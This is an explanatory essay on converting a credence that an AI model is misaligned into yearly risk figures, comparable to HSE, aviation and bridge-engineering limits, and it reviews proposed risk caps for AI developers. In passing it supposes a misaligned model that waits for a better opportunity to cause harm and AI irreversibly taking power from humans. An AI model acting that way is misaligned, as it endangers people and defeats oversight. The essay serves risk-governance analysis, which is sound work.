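# Comparing the probability that an AI model is misaligned with yearly limits on risk

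## Yearly safety limits and the probability that one model is misaligned

Regulators of dangerous industries usually state the risk they will allow as a frequency, such as the number of deaths, or of accidents of a given size, per year. One of the main worries about advanced artificial intelligence is that a model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend and that could lead it to cause severe harm. People who worry about this tend to give it a single probability instead of a yearly frequency. That probability is a credence, a measure of how sure someone is about a fact that is already fixed but that nobody yet knows.

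A yearly limit on accidents is hard to compare with the probability that a model is misaligned. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace and industrial safety, considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if the estimated frequency of accidents there that kill 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Suppose an AI developer is about to release a new model, internally or externally, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is misaligned. Since 1% is fifty times 1 in 5,000, the model seems to exceed the limit by a factor of fifty.

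The 1% can't be compared directly with the regulator's figure, because it is the probability that a model is misaligned, with no time period attached, while the regulator's figure is a yearly frequency of disaster. A misaligned model might never get an opportunity to do serious harm, or might do it within a week. The developer might retire it after six months, or release four more like it by the following summer. Depending on such things, a 1% probability of misalignment could imply a yearly risk of disaster well above the regulator's figure or well below it.

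AI developers have mostly not had to face the problem, because they rarely state limits in these units. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts the British nuclear industry's yearly limits with AI companies' reliance, for the most part, on capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model can do certain things. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) reported that no AI developer had explicitly set a tolerance as a probability and a severity. The paper recommends that developers do so, and gives the example of allowing at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

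### The British tolerability framework

HSE's figures go back to the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should have to tolerate. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 after an inquiry into a station at Hinkley Point. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the approach to hazards in general.

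HSE uses "tolerable" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech. Tolerating a risk means living with it for some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly, and continuing to reduce it where possible. An acceptable risk is one that people are prepared to take more or less as it stands.

The framework sorts risks into three regions. An activity in the unacceptable region may not go ahead, whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons for keeping the activity. In the broadly acceptable region, the risk is about as small as those people ignore in daily life, and HSE does not usually press for further reductions. The tolerable region lies between these two. People put up with risks there in return for benefits such as jobs and electricity, and they expect the operator to assess the risk properly, keep it as low as reasonably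 practicable and review it periodically. A tolerability limit is the upper boundary of the tolerable region.

HSE places that boundary at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for any one worker and 1 in 10,000 for any one member of the public who has the risk imposed on them. It considers a risk below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable for either group.

HSE based these numbers on risks that people in Britain already ran. A yearly risk of death of around 1 in 1,000 was the most that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers, faced more. HSE reasoned that the public should face no more than a tenth of that, or 1 in 10,000, which was also the average yearly chance of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the yearly chance of being electrocuted at home, a risk that does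 not change how people behave. Michael Barnes, who conducted the Hinkley Point inquiry, wanted a public limit of 1 in 100,000. HSE adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations but kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large industrial plants in general.

The upper limits are lenient for most industries. In 1999/2000 the death rate was 1 in 21,438 in British construction and 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, against a limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE said that the limits "rarely bite" and described them as guidelines for people to interpret with common sense.

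In practice, therefore, the main constraint is usually the duty that applies below the limit, known as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator must go on reducing a risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Lewis (2007), in *Risk Criteria*, a consultant's guide for the oil, gas and petrochemical industries, lists as a common misconception the belief that being under the limit satisfies this duty. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how AI developers might argue for the safety of their systems, proposes ALARP as a way to ease the difficulty of assessing a release that carries even a negligible chance of ending humanity. The severity of that harm looks infinite, so multiplying it by a probability gives no guidance.

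Limits on the risk to one person don't account for how many people a single accident could kill. A factory beside a village and an identical factory beside a city may expose each neighbour to the same risk, yet an accident at the city site could kill far more people. The risk of accidents that kill many people at once is called societal risk. HSE's criterion for it, given in the opening example, is that the risk of a single major industrial activity causing an accident that kills 50 or more people should be no more than 1 in 5,000 a year. A single activity means something like all the chemical plant that one company controls on one site.

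That figure also came from a particular place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where HSE had surveyed the industrial installations for their potential to cause a major accident among the people living around them. After the safety improvements that followed, the calculated risk of an accident capable of causing more than 1,500 casualties was about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers deemed the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE compared this with the specification for the Thames Barrier, which allowed less than a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a freak tide overtopping it. It concluded that 1 in 1,000 was perhaps the most that society would tolerate for a major disaster where it had little choice, and that people might reasonably demand a lower risk where they could decline the hazard altogether. The risk from a developer releasing a new model is plainly one that can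 be declined.

An official committee on the transport of dangerous substances took a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents causing 500 deaths from Canvey. By 2001, HSE was using the same frequency for accidents causing 50 deaths, which is about ten times as strict.

HSE wrote that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. A misaligned model resembles a chemical works even less than those do, so the caution matters for AI. In *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, its since-withdrawn instructions for inspectors of major chemical sites, HSE acknowledged that Britain had no other criterion. It also told inspectors that policy at the time was not to enforce risk reduction on societal grounds alone.

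### How to read an F–N curve

Engineers usually show societal risk on an F–N curve, which plots F, the expected number of accidents per year that kill N or more people, against N. Both axes normally run in powers of ten, because the accidents of interest range from a few deaths to thousands and from one a decade to one in a million years.

An analyst builds the curve by listing possible accidents, estimating the frequency and death toll of each, and, for each N, adding up the frequencies of the accidents that kill at least N people. Suppose a site has three possible accidents: one that kills 10 people and happens once in 500 years, one that kills 100 and happens once in 20,000 years, and one that kills 1,000 and happens once in a million years. At N = 1,000 only the largest accident counts, so F is 1 in a million per year. At N = 100 the two larger accidents count, and F is 51 in a million.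 At N = 10 all three count, and F is slightly over 2 in 1,000. Lowering N can only add accidents, so the curve never rises from left to right.

The regulator's limit is a sloping line on the same graph, and a site fails if any part of its curve lies above the line. HSE's criterion fixes a single point, 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year. The inspectors' guidance drew a line through it with a slope of −1, which means that ten times the deaths must be ten times as rare. Frequency times deaths therefore equals 0.01 everywhere on the line. The line allows 10 or more deaths once in 1,000 years, 100 or more once in 10,000 years, and 1,000 or more once in 100,000 years. The invented site is well inside the limit for its two larger accidents, but its frequency of 10 or more deaths is twice the limit, so its operator would have to start by reducing the risk from the smallest accident.

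A steeper line reflects extra aversion to large disasters. Lewis gives the example of a company that thinks it could survive an accident with 10 or more deaths every 10 years, but one with 100 or more only every 300 years. The line through those points has a slope of about −1.5. Regulators don't agree on where such lines should go, and the upper limits that Lewis collected from around the world differ by a factor of more than 100.

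Plotting the developer's 1% probability of misalignment on this graph would require estimates of how many people a misaligned model would kill and how often per year.

### A credence is not a failure rate

Suppose a coin has landed and someone's hand is covering it. A person who cannot see the coin may have a credence of one half that it shows heads, but if the hand is lifted a hundred times, the coin will show the same face every time. The one half describes the person's uncertainty about which face is up.

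Engineers who certify safety-critical software face this problem too, because software does not wear out and a frozen program either contains a dangerous fault or does not. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes two reasons why the program's failures are still uncertain. The uncertainty is epistemic because the assessor does not know which inputs would trigger a failure, and aleatory because chance determines which inputs will turn up in use. Zhao writes about the reliability of ordinary service, which he keeps apart from safety, but the distinction applies equally to hidden goals. Whether a given model is misaligned is an epistemic question, but chance partly determines when a misaligned model will meet a situation in which it can do great damage.

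Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, put the difference into a formula. Let p be the assessor's probability that a piece of aircraft software is free of faults, and let q be the chance that it fails on any one flight if it is faulty. The probability that it survives n independent flights without failing is

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The first term does not depend on n, because software with no fault will survive any number of flights. The probability of survival therefore never drops below p.

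Suppose, for illustration, that p is 99%, which leaves a 1% credence that the software is faulty, and that faulty software fails on one flight in 1,000. The chance of failure on the first flight is then 1% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. A mechanical part that fails at random on one flight in 100,000, independently on each flight, has the same chance of failing on the first flight. Over a million flights, however, the mechanical part is almost certain to fail, while the software still has only a 1% chance of ever failing.

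| | Software with a 1% credence of a fault | Part that fails at random |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure on the first flight | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 flights | about 0.6% | about 1% |
| Chance of at least one failure in a million flights | 1% | over 99.9% |

The opening example has the same structure. The model either has the harmful goals or it does not, and every copy comes from the same training, so a million conversations with it are not a million independent chances of misalignment. However long the developer keeps the model in use, the chance that it causes a disaster through misalignment cannot exceed 1%. By contrast, an industrial site exactly at HSE's limit has about a 2% chance of a major accident in a century, and that chance keeps rising towards certainty for as long as the site operates.

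This picture is simplified in two ways. Developers keep training their models, which may change the models' goals, so a long-lived product can have several separate chances of being misaligned. Misalignment may also come in degrees or appear only in some circumstances, in which case the probability that a model is misaligned depends on which cases the definition counts.

A regulator's yearly figure is also an estimate, since nobody has observed Canvey Island for 5,000 years. HSE described some of its accident estimates as no more than "a complex set of expert judgements", based partly on the known failure rates of components. But those judgements concern a process that repeats: valves stick and operators make mistakes year after year, and each year brings a new chance that such failures will combine to cause an accident. Whether a finished model has harmful goals is not decided afresh each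 year.

### State risk, step risk and the unit of a limit

A state risk comes from being in a situation and grows for as long as the situation lasts. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving into a new situation, and people incur it once. On the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the topic page *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his book *Superintelligence*, while noting some earlier mentions.

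Asteroids are the page's example of a state risk. The chance that one of a given size hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one does so by 2029, because there is another year in which it could happen. With a step risk, the total does not generally depend on how long the step takes, so we can't conclude in general whether to hurry or delay. The page calls AI perhaps the clearest case of a step risk.

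Yearly limits suit state risks. A chemical works next to a housing estate endangers its neighbours for as long as it operates, so it makes sense to ask how much danger each year of operation adds. Releasing a model whose goals are unknown is closer to a step risk, since the developer takes on the whole 1% with one decision. The match is imperfect because a misaligned model may act on any day that it remains in use, so the length of use also matters, as it does for the chemical works. The mismatch in the opening example arises from applying a yearly unit, which suits state risks, to a risk that comes mostly from a step.

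Regulators use several units for risk limits, and a limit is hard to interpret without its reference period, which is the length of time or the single act it applies to. HSE's definition of risk covers both, as the probability of an undesirable event "in a specified period or as the result of a specified situation". *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025), a LessWrong post, collects limits from many fields. It is a secondary source compiled with research help from language models, and it gives its figures as logarithms, which the table converts to ordinary odds.

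| Reference period | What the limit covers | Limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant-year | Risk of death from a British nuclear plant | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* |
| Flight-hour | Catastrophic failure of an aircraft under US rules | Less than 1 in a billion | *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* |
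| Launch | Risk from a US space launch to the most endangered member of the public | 1 in a million | Zamalloa-Chion |
| Demand (each occasion on which a safety system has to act) | Dangerous failure of an electronic safety system, strictest level | 1 in 10,000 | Zamalloa-Chion |
| Operating hour | Dangerous failure of a system in frequent or constant use, same level | 1 in 100 million | Zamalloa-Chion |
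| Lifetime | Failure of a US highway bridge over a typical 75 years | About 1 in 4,300 | Zamalloa-Chion |

The rows for a demand and an operating hour come from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It has two scales because a shutdown system that has to act once a year and a controller that runs continuously do not fail in comparable ways. Zhao says more generally that failure per demand and failure per hour "are not interchangeable". Aviation also has a lifetime target. Rushby and colleagues describe it as a requirement that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure in the whole life of all aircraft of a type, which may mean as many as a billion flights.

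Converting between some of these units takes only arithmetic. A billion flight-hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one plane. European building rules set a target failure probability for an ordinary house or office of roughly 1 in 780,000 for a single year and 1 in 14,000 for fifty years. The second figure is about fifty times higher because the building faces new storms and snowfalls each year. The developer's 1% cannot be divided up in this way without estimating how likely a misaligned model is to cause the disaster and how that probability is spread over the time the model is in use.

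## Converting one probability into a yearly figure

To turn the developer's 1% into a yearly risk of disaster, someone has to estimate how quickly a misaligned model would cause one and how long the developer will keep the model in use. The simplest conversion uses three numbers. The credence that the model is misaligned is p, the hazard rate of a disaster if it is misaligned is h, and the number of years that it stays in use is T. (In the formula for aircraft software, p had the opposite meaning, the probability that the software had no fault.)

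### The formula

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. A constant hazard rate of 0.5 a year gives less than a 50% chance of a disaster within a year. If the year is split into twelve months, each has a chance of 0.5 ÷ 12, or about 4.2%. The chance of getting through all twelve without a disaster is 0.958 to the power of 12, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of a disaster. This is below 50% because the first disaster can happen in a later month only if the earlier months passed without one. As the intervals get shorter, the chance approaches 39.3%, which is 1 − e^(−0.5), where e is about 2.718. For a constant hazard rate of h a year, the chance of a disaster within T years is 1 − e^(−hT).

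*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of rules for slowing AI development, gives the example of a catastrophe with a hazard rate of 0.01 a month. Over a year the hazard adds up to 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. Conversely, a 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.386. The probability depends only on the total hazard, so the rate need not stay constant. A developer who expects it to change can replace hT, the rate multiplied by time, with the sum of the hazards over the period.

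The chance 1 − e^(−hT) applies only to a misaligned model. A model without harmful goals cannot cause a disaster through misalignment, so the developer multiplies by p:

lifetime risk = p(1 − e^(−hT)).

Lifetime risk is the probability that the model causes the disaster at any time while it is in use. If the model stays in use for at least a year, its first-year risk is p(1 − e^(−h)). This is the software formula, with time in place of flights and the chance of failure in place of the chance of survival. The cumulative risk levels off at p as the years pass.

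Multiplying p by h before converting the hazard rate into a probability is an easy mistake to make. With a 1% credence and an h of 0.5, this gives an overall hazard rate of 0.005 a year, which Gan's conversion turns into a probability of 0.50% for one year, when the correct figure is 0.39%. Over ten years the result is 4.9%, which is impossible when the credence is only 1%. Gan's calculation has no p because it covers a whole period of AI development, in which every month of operation and every gain in capability adds new danger.

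### A worked example

In this example, p is 1%, h is 0.5 a year and T is two years. These values are invented, and nobody has measured h for a real model. A hazard rate of 0.5 a year means a misaligned model would take two years on average to cause a disaster if nobody withdrew it first.

Over two years, hT is 1, and the chance that a misaligned model causes a disaster is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. In the other 37% of cases, the developer retires the misaligned model before it does serious harm, perhaps without learning that it was misaligned. Multiplying 63% by p gives a lifetime risk of 0.63%.

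The first year accounts for 0.39% and the second for 0.24%. A first-year risk of 0.39% is about 1 in 250, or roughly 20 times HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000. Comparing 1% directly with the limit, as in the opening example, gave a factor of 50.

To meet the limit without changing h, the developer would have to lower p to 0.0002 ÷ 0.393, or about 1 in 2,000. Retiring the model sooner would help less. If the developer withdrew it after six months and released nothing in its place, the risk for that year would be 0.22%, still 11 times the limit.

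The first-year risk cannot exceed p, because 1 − e^(−h) is always less than 1. It comes close to p when a misaligned model acts quickly. In the table, p stays at 1% and the hazard rate varies.

| Hazard rate if misaligned, per year | Average wait for a disaster | First-year risk at p = 1% | Two-year risk at p = 1% | Highest p with a first-year risk within 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 years | 0.01% | 0.02% | 1 in 50 |
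| 0.1 | 10 years | 0.10% | 0.18% | 1 in 480 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 0.39% | 0.63% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2 | 6 months | 0.86% | 0.98% | 1 in 4,300 |
| 12 | 1 month | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1 in 5,000 |

A model with a 1% chance of being misaligned meets the limit only if h is below about 0.02 a year, which means a misaligned model would take more than about 50 years on average to cause a disaster. Few people who worry about misalignment would expect a misaligned model capable of great harm to take that long.

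The last column also shows that a single model with a credence below 1 in 5,000 meets the limit at any hazard rate, so a regulator who trusts the credence can decide without knowing h. Above 1 in 5,000, the regulator needs an estimate of h.

### Dividing by a number of years

A common shortcut is to divide p by some number of years, but the result depends on the number chosen. Dividing 1% by 50 years gives 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000, which puts the developer's model exactly at the limit. Dividing by 100 would put it at half the limit, and dividing by the two years the model is actually in use would put it at 25 times the limit.

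Dividing a multi-year risk by the number of years works for a chemical plant whose chance of a major accident is the same every year and independent of other years. If that chance is 1 in 5,000, the 50-year risk is almost exactly 1%, and dividing it by 50 recovers the yearly figure.

If the developer kept the model in use for 50 years, with h still at 0.5, the model's 50-year risk would be 1%, the same as the plant's. The plant's risk would be spread evenly over the period, but 39% of the model's risk would fall in the first year and 92% in the first five. The model would be about 20 times as dangerous as the plant in the first year, but by the fiftieth, if nothing had gone wrong, it would be far less dangerous.

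Dividing by 50 is correct only if a misaligned model is certain to cause a disaster within 50 years and is equally likely to cause it in each of those years. This is implausible because the model's developer will probably replace it within a couple of years.

Dividing the lifetime risk by the actual time in use is more defensible. In the worked example, this gives a true average of 0.63% ÷ 2, or 0.32% a year. That is still about a fifth lower than the first-year figure, and a yearly limit has to hold in the worst year as well as on average.

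Collections of safety limits use the same shortcut. Zamalloa-Chion also gives the US highway-bridge target of about 1 in 4,300 over 75 years as roughly 1 in 320,000 per year, which is the lifetime figure divided by 75. Whether this division is valid depends on what makes bridges fail.

### When structural engineers can divide

Structural engineers have had to think carefully about this conversion because their rules set targets for several reference periods. *EN 1990:2002* (2002), the British Standards Institution's edition of the European code on the basis of structural design, sets the target probability of failure for an ordinary house or office at about 1.3 in a million for one year and 7 in 100,000 for fifty years. It states these targets as reliability indices of 4.7 and 3.8, where a higher number means a safer structure.

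The two targets nearly agree because the code converts between reference periods with a simple rule, in which the chance of surviving n years is the chance of surviving one year raised to the power n. BSI attaches a condition to the rule. It applies when the main uncertainty comes from loads whose yearly maximum is statistically independent from one year to the next. Wind and snow come close to this, since the worst storm of one winter reveals little about the worst storm of the next. (A newer edition, BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026), exists, so these are the 2002 figures.)

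The condition fails for the strength of the structure itself. An engineer doesn't know exactly how strong or how heavy a finished bridge is, but its strength and weight stay the same from year to year. A bridge built with poor concrete still has poor concrete the next year. De Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars (2023), of the Dutch research institute TNO, argued in *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts* that the code's one-year and fifty-year targets therefore do not match for practical structures.

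De Vries and colleagues estimated the size of the mismatch for a bridge with a 50-metre span. The bridge fails if its strength is less than the combined effect of its own weight and the traffic on it. Measurements on a Dutch motorway supplied the traffic loads. Only the heaviest traffic load changes from year to year, while the strength, the weight and the errors in the engineers' model stay constant. The researchers set the average strength so that the bridge just met the fifty-year target of 3.8, then calculated the chance of failure in each year, given that the bridge had survived until then.

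They did this for a concrete bridge, whose own weight makes up 70% of the load, and for a steel bridge, where traffic makes up 70%. They also gave the two theoretical extremes. The probabilities and shares in the table are approximate because they were converted from their rounded indices.

| Case, each with a fifty-year failure probability of about 72 in a million | Reliability index in the first year | Failure probability in the first year | Share of the fifty-year risk |
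|---|---|---|---|
| All years independent | 4.7 | 1.3 in a million | 2% |
| Steel bridge, mostly traffic load | 4.6 | 2.1 in a million | 3% |
| Concrete bridge, mostly its own weight | 4.3 | 8.5 in a million | 12% |
| Everything fixed from the start | 3.8 | 72 in a million | 100% |

Dividing by 50 is only slightly wrong for the steel bridge, but it understates the concrete bridge's first-year risk by a factor of about six. Bridges that are too weak tend to fail early, so the ones still standing after twenty years are stronger on average than the ones that opened.

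The last row is the clearest case. A bridge that carries only its own weight either collapses as soon as its supports are removed or keeps standing unless it deteriorates. Without deterioration, all of its fifty-year risk falls in the first year, so dividing by 50 would understate that year's risk by a factor of fifty.

An AI model's goals correspond to the strength of the bridge, and the situations it meets in use correspond to the traffic. A misaligned model that acts at the first opportunity is like the bridge that cannot hold its own weight. With h at 0.5, the model's two-year risk is 1.6 times its first-year risk. The ratio would be almost exactly 2 if the years were independent and 1 if everything were settled at once. It falls between these values because the timing of the model's first opportunity still depends on chance.

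Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the engineer sees a way to reduce it with more data or better models. Test loads can reveal a weak bridge before it opens. Similarly, testing an AI model before release may raise or lower the estimated probability that it is misaligned.

Engineers have also looked for a rule between full dependence and full independence. Holicky, Diamantidis and Sykora (2018), in *Reliability levels related to different reference periods and consequence classes*, proposed an "independence interval" of k years and treated failures in successive blocks of k years as independent. With a ten-year interval, fifty years contain five independent blocks. If failures within each block are completely dependent, the one-year risk is a fifth of the fifty-year risk, compared with a fiftieth under full independence. *Target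 reliabilities for key members in building structures* (2025) also treats the correlation between failures in successive years as central when it derives yearly targets from current European practice. If a developer never retrains a model, the independence interval for the model's goals is its whole time in use.

Even the loads are not fully independent from year to year. *Bayesian Network Enhanced with Structural Reliability Methods* (2012) notes that engineers commonly treat each year's maximum load as independent, although errors in their statistics and models affect every year alike. For example, an engineer who underestimates how strong storms can be will underestimate them every year.

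The hazard rate h of a misaligned model has the same problem, since an error in h applies to every year of use. A developer who is unsure about h should calculate the first-year risk for each plausible value and average the results, because averaging the hazard rates first overstates the risk. Suppose the developer thinks a misaligned model is equally likely to take about a month to act, on average (h = 12), or about a century (h = 0.01). The average hazard rate is about 6, which gives a first-year risk of nearly 1%. Averaging the two risks instead gives about 0.5%.

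De Vries and colleagues also looked at a steel bridge that wears out from repeated traffic. Fatigue builds up slowly, so the bridge becomes more dangerous with age. They recommend checking the first year for overload and the last year for fatigue. They favour yearly requirements because a lifetime limit lets several very safe years make up for one that is unacceptably dangerous. A developer who expects to give a model more power over time should likewise calculate the risk in each year, since it may be higher in later years than in the first.

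BSI describes the probabilities in the European code as notional values for comparing structures and calibrating rules, so they are not forecasts. It adds that the actual frequency of failure depends significantly on human error, which the calculations leave out. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* (2025) found that reliability varied widely among structures designed to the code, and that a non-negligible share fell short of the lifetime target. Structural engineering therefore gives AI developers a method for converting between reference periods, but no reason to copy its numbers.

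### What a credence leaves out

Someone who reports only a 1% chance that a model is misaligned has not estimated h, T or the severity of the harm, each of which can greatly change the yearly figure.

The hazard rate depends on what the model can do, what access the developer gives it, how well people monitor it, and whether a misaligned model would take the first opportunity or wait for a better one. It also has to be based on the same definition of misalignment as p. Counting mild or occasional misbehaviour as misalignment raises p, but it makes the average misaligned model less dangerous, so h should be lower. A developer with a credence of 10% and a hazard rate of 0.04 faces the same first-year risk, 0.39%, as one with a credence of 1% and a hazard rate of 0.5.

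The time in use is the easiest of the three to estimate, because the developer partly controls it. The developer loses that control if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because other people can then run the model for as long as they like. As T grows, the lifetime risk rises towards p, but the first-year risk stays the same.

HSE's limit covers only accidents that kill 50 or more people, so h must be the rate of disasters at least that large. Suppose a misaligned model would cause serious incidents at a rate of 0.5 a year, and one in ten of them would kill 50 or more people. If the developer kept the model running after the smaller incidents, h would be 0.05 and the first-year risk would be 0.049%, about 2.4 times the limit. If the developer withdrew the model after the first incident of any size, the risk would be 0.039%, about twice the limit. The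 HSE inspectors' line is stricter for larger disasters, allowing accidents that kill 1,000 or more people only once in 100,000 years. If every disaster in the original example killed at least that many, its first-year risk of 0.39% would be almost 400 times that limit.

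## The case for a yearly limit on each developer

A regulator can limit the total risk that a developer creates in a year without estimating p, h and T for every model. The developer, or outside assessors, can work out how much each model adds. The developer then chooses how to stay under the limit, for instance by restricting what its models can do or retiring them sooner.

A yearly limit on each developer applies to the combined risk from all its models. In the worked example, a model with a 1% chance of being misaligned had a first-year risk of 0.39%. Under a yearly limit of 1%, a developer could deploy two of these models at the start of the year, for a total risk of about 0.8%, but a third would exceed the limit by raising the total to about 1.2%. A limit of 0.5% on each model would allow any number of them.

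Those totals assume that the models' chances of being misaligned are independent. Models from one developer are trained similarly, so they may all be misaligned or all be sound. In that extreme case, three models have a combined first-year risk of about 0.78%, and the third stays within the limit. A developer under a yearly limit therefore needs to judge how alike its models are, as well as how dangerous each one is.

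A yearly limit can also cover several kinds of harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe how the US space industry replaced separate limits for flying debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches, each of 30 in a million, with a single limit of 100 in a million. The researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that stating different dangers in the same units helps a company spread its safety effort sensibly. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for autonomy and persuasion may accept far more risk from one than from the other without intending to.

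Yearly limits would also let the public compare risks between industries, such as the risk from an AI developer and the risk from a power station. A yearly figure would suit regular reporting too. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve companies' published safety policies, new legislation increasingly builds those policies into reporting requirements. However, the Future of Life Institute found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that even the more complete policies sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, and it urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

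A fixed yearly limit on a developer's total risk also has the advantage that it would not rise when competitors are reckless. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies have begun to judge a model by how much risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose. If every company does this, each new model can look like a small addition while the total keeps growing.

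### Two proposals for yearly figures

Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit on AI risk might count harm that occurs within twelve months, which would match the yearly business cycle. They add that a shorter period calls for a stricter limit, because it contains a smaller part of the overall risk. They also note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a model could help someone start the work without any of the resulting deaths occurring within the twelve months.

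A misaligned model that waits for a good opportunity creates the same gap, because much of its risk falls in later years. Repeating the assessment every year would catch the later risk while the developer can still withdraw the model, but it would be too late if the developer had already published the model's weights or a terrorist had already learned what they needed.

Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, mainly because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. A company that exceeded its limit might have to run more tests, perhaps with outside evaluators, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. The researchers would use risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds, which companies can check more easily.

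Campos and colleagues at SaferAI go further in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They want each developer to commit to a maximum level of risk, preferably stated as the probability of a given amount of damage per unit of time. The 10% yearly limit for critical infrastructure, mentioned earlier, is a simpler version for use while severity remains hard to quantify. Campos and colleagues think that regulators should set the figure through a democratic process and that, until then, developers should consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

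Developers then have to apply the figure to daily decisions. Campos and colleagues propose translating it into paired measurements of what the model can do and how well the safeguards work. For example, a developer might ask experts which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large company by ten percentage points. Once the developer has set the tolerable risk and measured the model's abilities, it can work out the minimum strength of the safeguards.

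The 10% limit in the example could apply to the whole industry or to each developer. If it applies to the whole industry, society accepts about one such attack a decade. If it applies separately to each of five developers, the chance of at least one attack is about 41% a year, assuming their risks are independent. Campos and colleagues define a tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, which favours applying the limit to the whole industry. A regulator would then have to divide the 10% among the developers.

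### A cap of 1% a month

The most detailed proposal limits risk by the month. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group known for its forecasts of AI progress, describes four ways to slow AI development, from a temporary pause to a cap on risk. It appeared the week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for a deliberate slowdown. Its example of a cap is a rule that "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month", where existential risk means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The group considers a risk cap the best option in principle, but the hardest to prepare and run well.

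Under the cap, the government would appoint several outside assessors and give them employee-level access to each company. Each assessor would estimate the risk from the company's operations over a specific future period, and the government would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company. The assessors have to estimate the risk in advance because nobody could learn from a catastrophe of this kind after it happened.

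The AI Futures Project derived the 1% from what the United States might achieve alone. Its example covers the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes power from humans. Regulation might cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. Assuming three leading companies, the group arrived at a risk of roughly 1% per company per month. It offered the numbers only as an illustration and said it was highly uncertain about them.

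The monthly limit for each company depends on how long the period lasts. A 40% chance corresponds to a total hazard of 0.51, or 0.17 for each of the three companies. Over 18 months that is 0.95% a month, which matches the group's figure. But the regulation is supposed to slow development, and if it added a year, the same 40% chance would allow each company only about 0.57% a month. Three companies each running a risk of 1% a month for 30 months would together reach about 59%.

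If a company has a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe each month, its chance of causing one within a year is about 11%. For three such companies together, the chance is about 30%. The table converts some of the limits discussed so far to yearly probabilities.

| Limit | Harm it covers | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project example, three companies together | Existential catastrophe | About 30% |
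| The same example, one company | Existential catastrophe | About 11% |
| Example in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* | A language model enables damage to critical infrastructure | 10% |
| HSE, one major industrial site | Accident that kills 50 or more people | 0.02% |
| British nuclear plant, upper limit | Death of any one member of the public | 0.01% |
| US aviation, one aircraft flying all year | Catastrophic failure | About 0.0009% |

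The cap for one company is more than 500 times HSE's limit, although the harm is far worse. The group itself called the cap "enormously high" and compared its 1 in 100 per month with the 1 in a billion per flight-hour allowed in US aviation. Over a full year, the first risk is about 13,000 times the second.

HSE started from risks that people already lived with, while the AI Futures Project started from what a government could achieve without losing its technological lead. The project's 1% cap is therefore closer to an estimate of the best available outcome than to a limit on tolerable risk, and someone who thinks that no benefit justifies such a risk has no reason to accept it. The group expects even this cap to be very hard to meet because models would be changing so quickly.

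The group prefers a cap on risk to simpler rules because a cap rewards anything that makes a company safer. Unlike a rule about computing power, it would give a company credit for using a less efficient but safer kind of model, or for withdrawing a model it had caught misbehaving. The group also concedes that companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and that a hostile government could use a subjective assessment to punish a company it disliked.

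### Gan's model of a monthly ceiling

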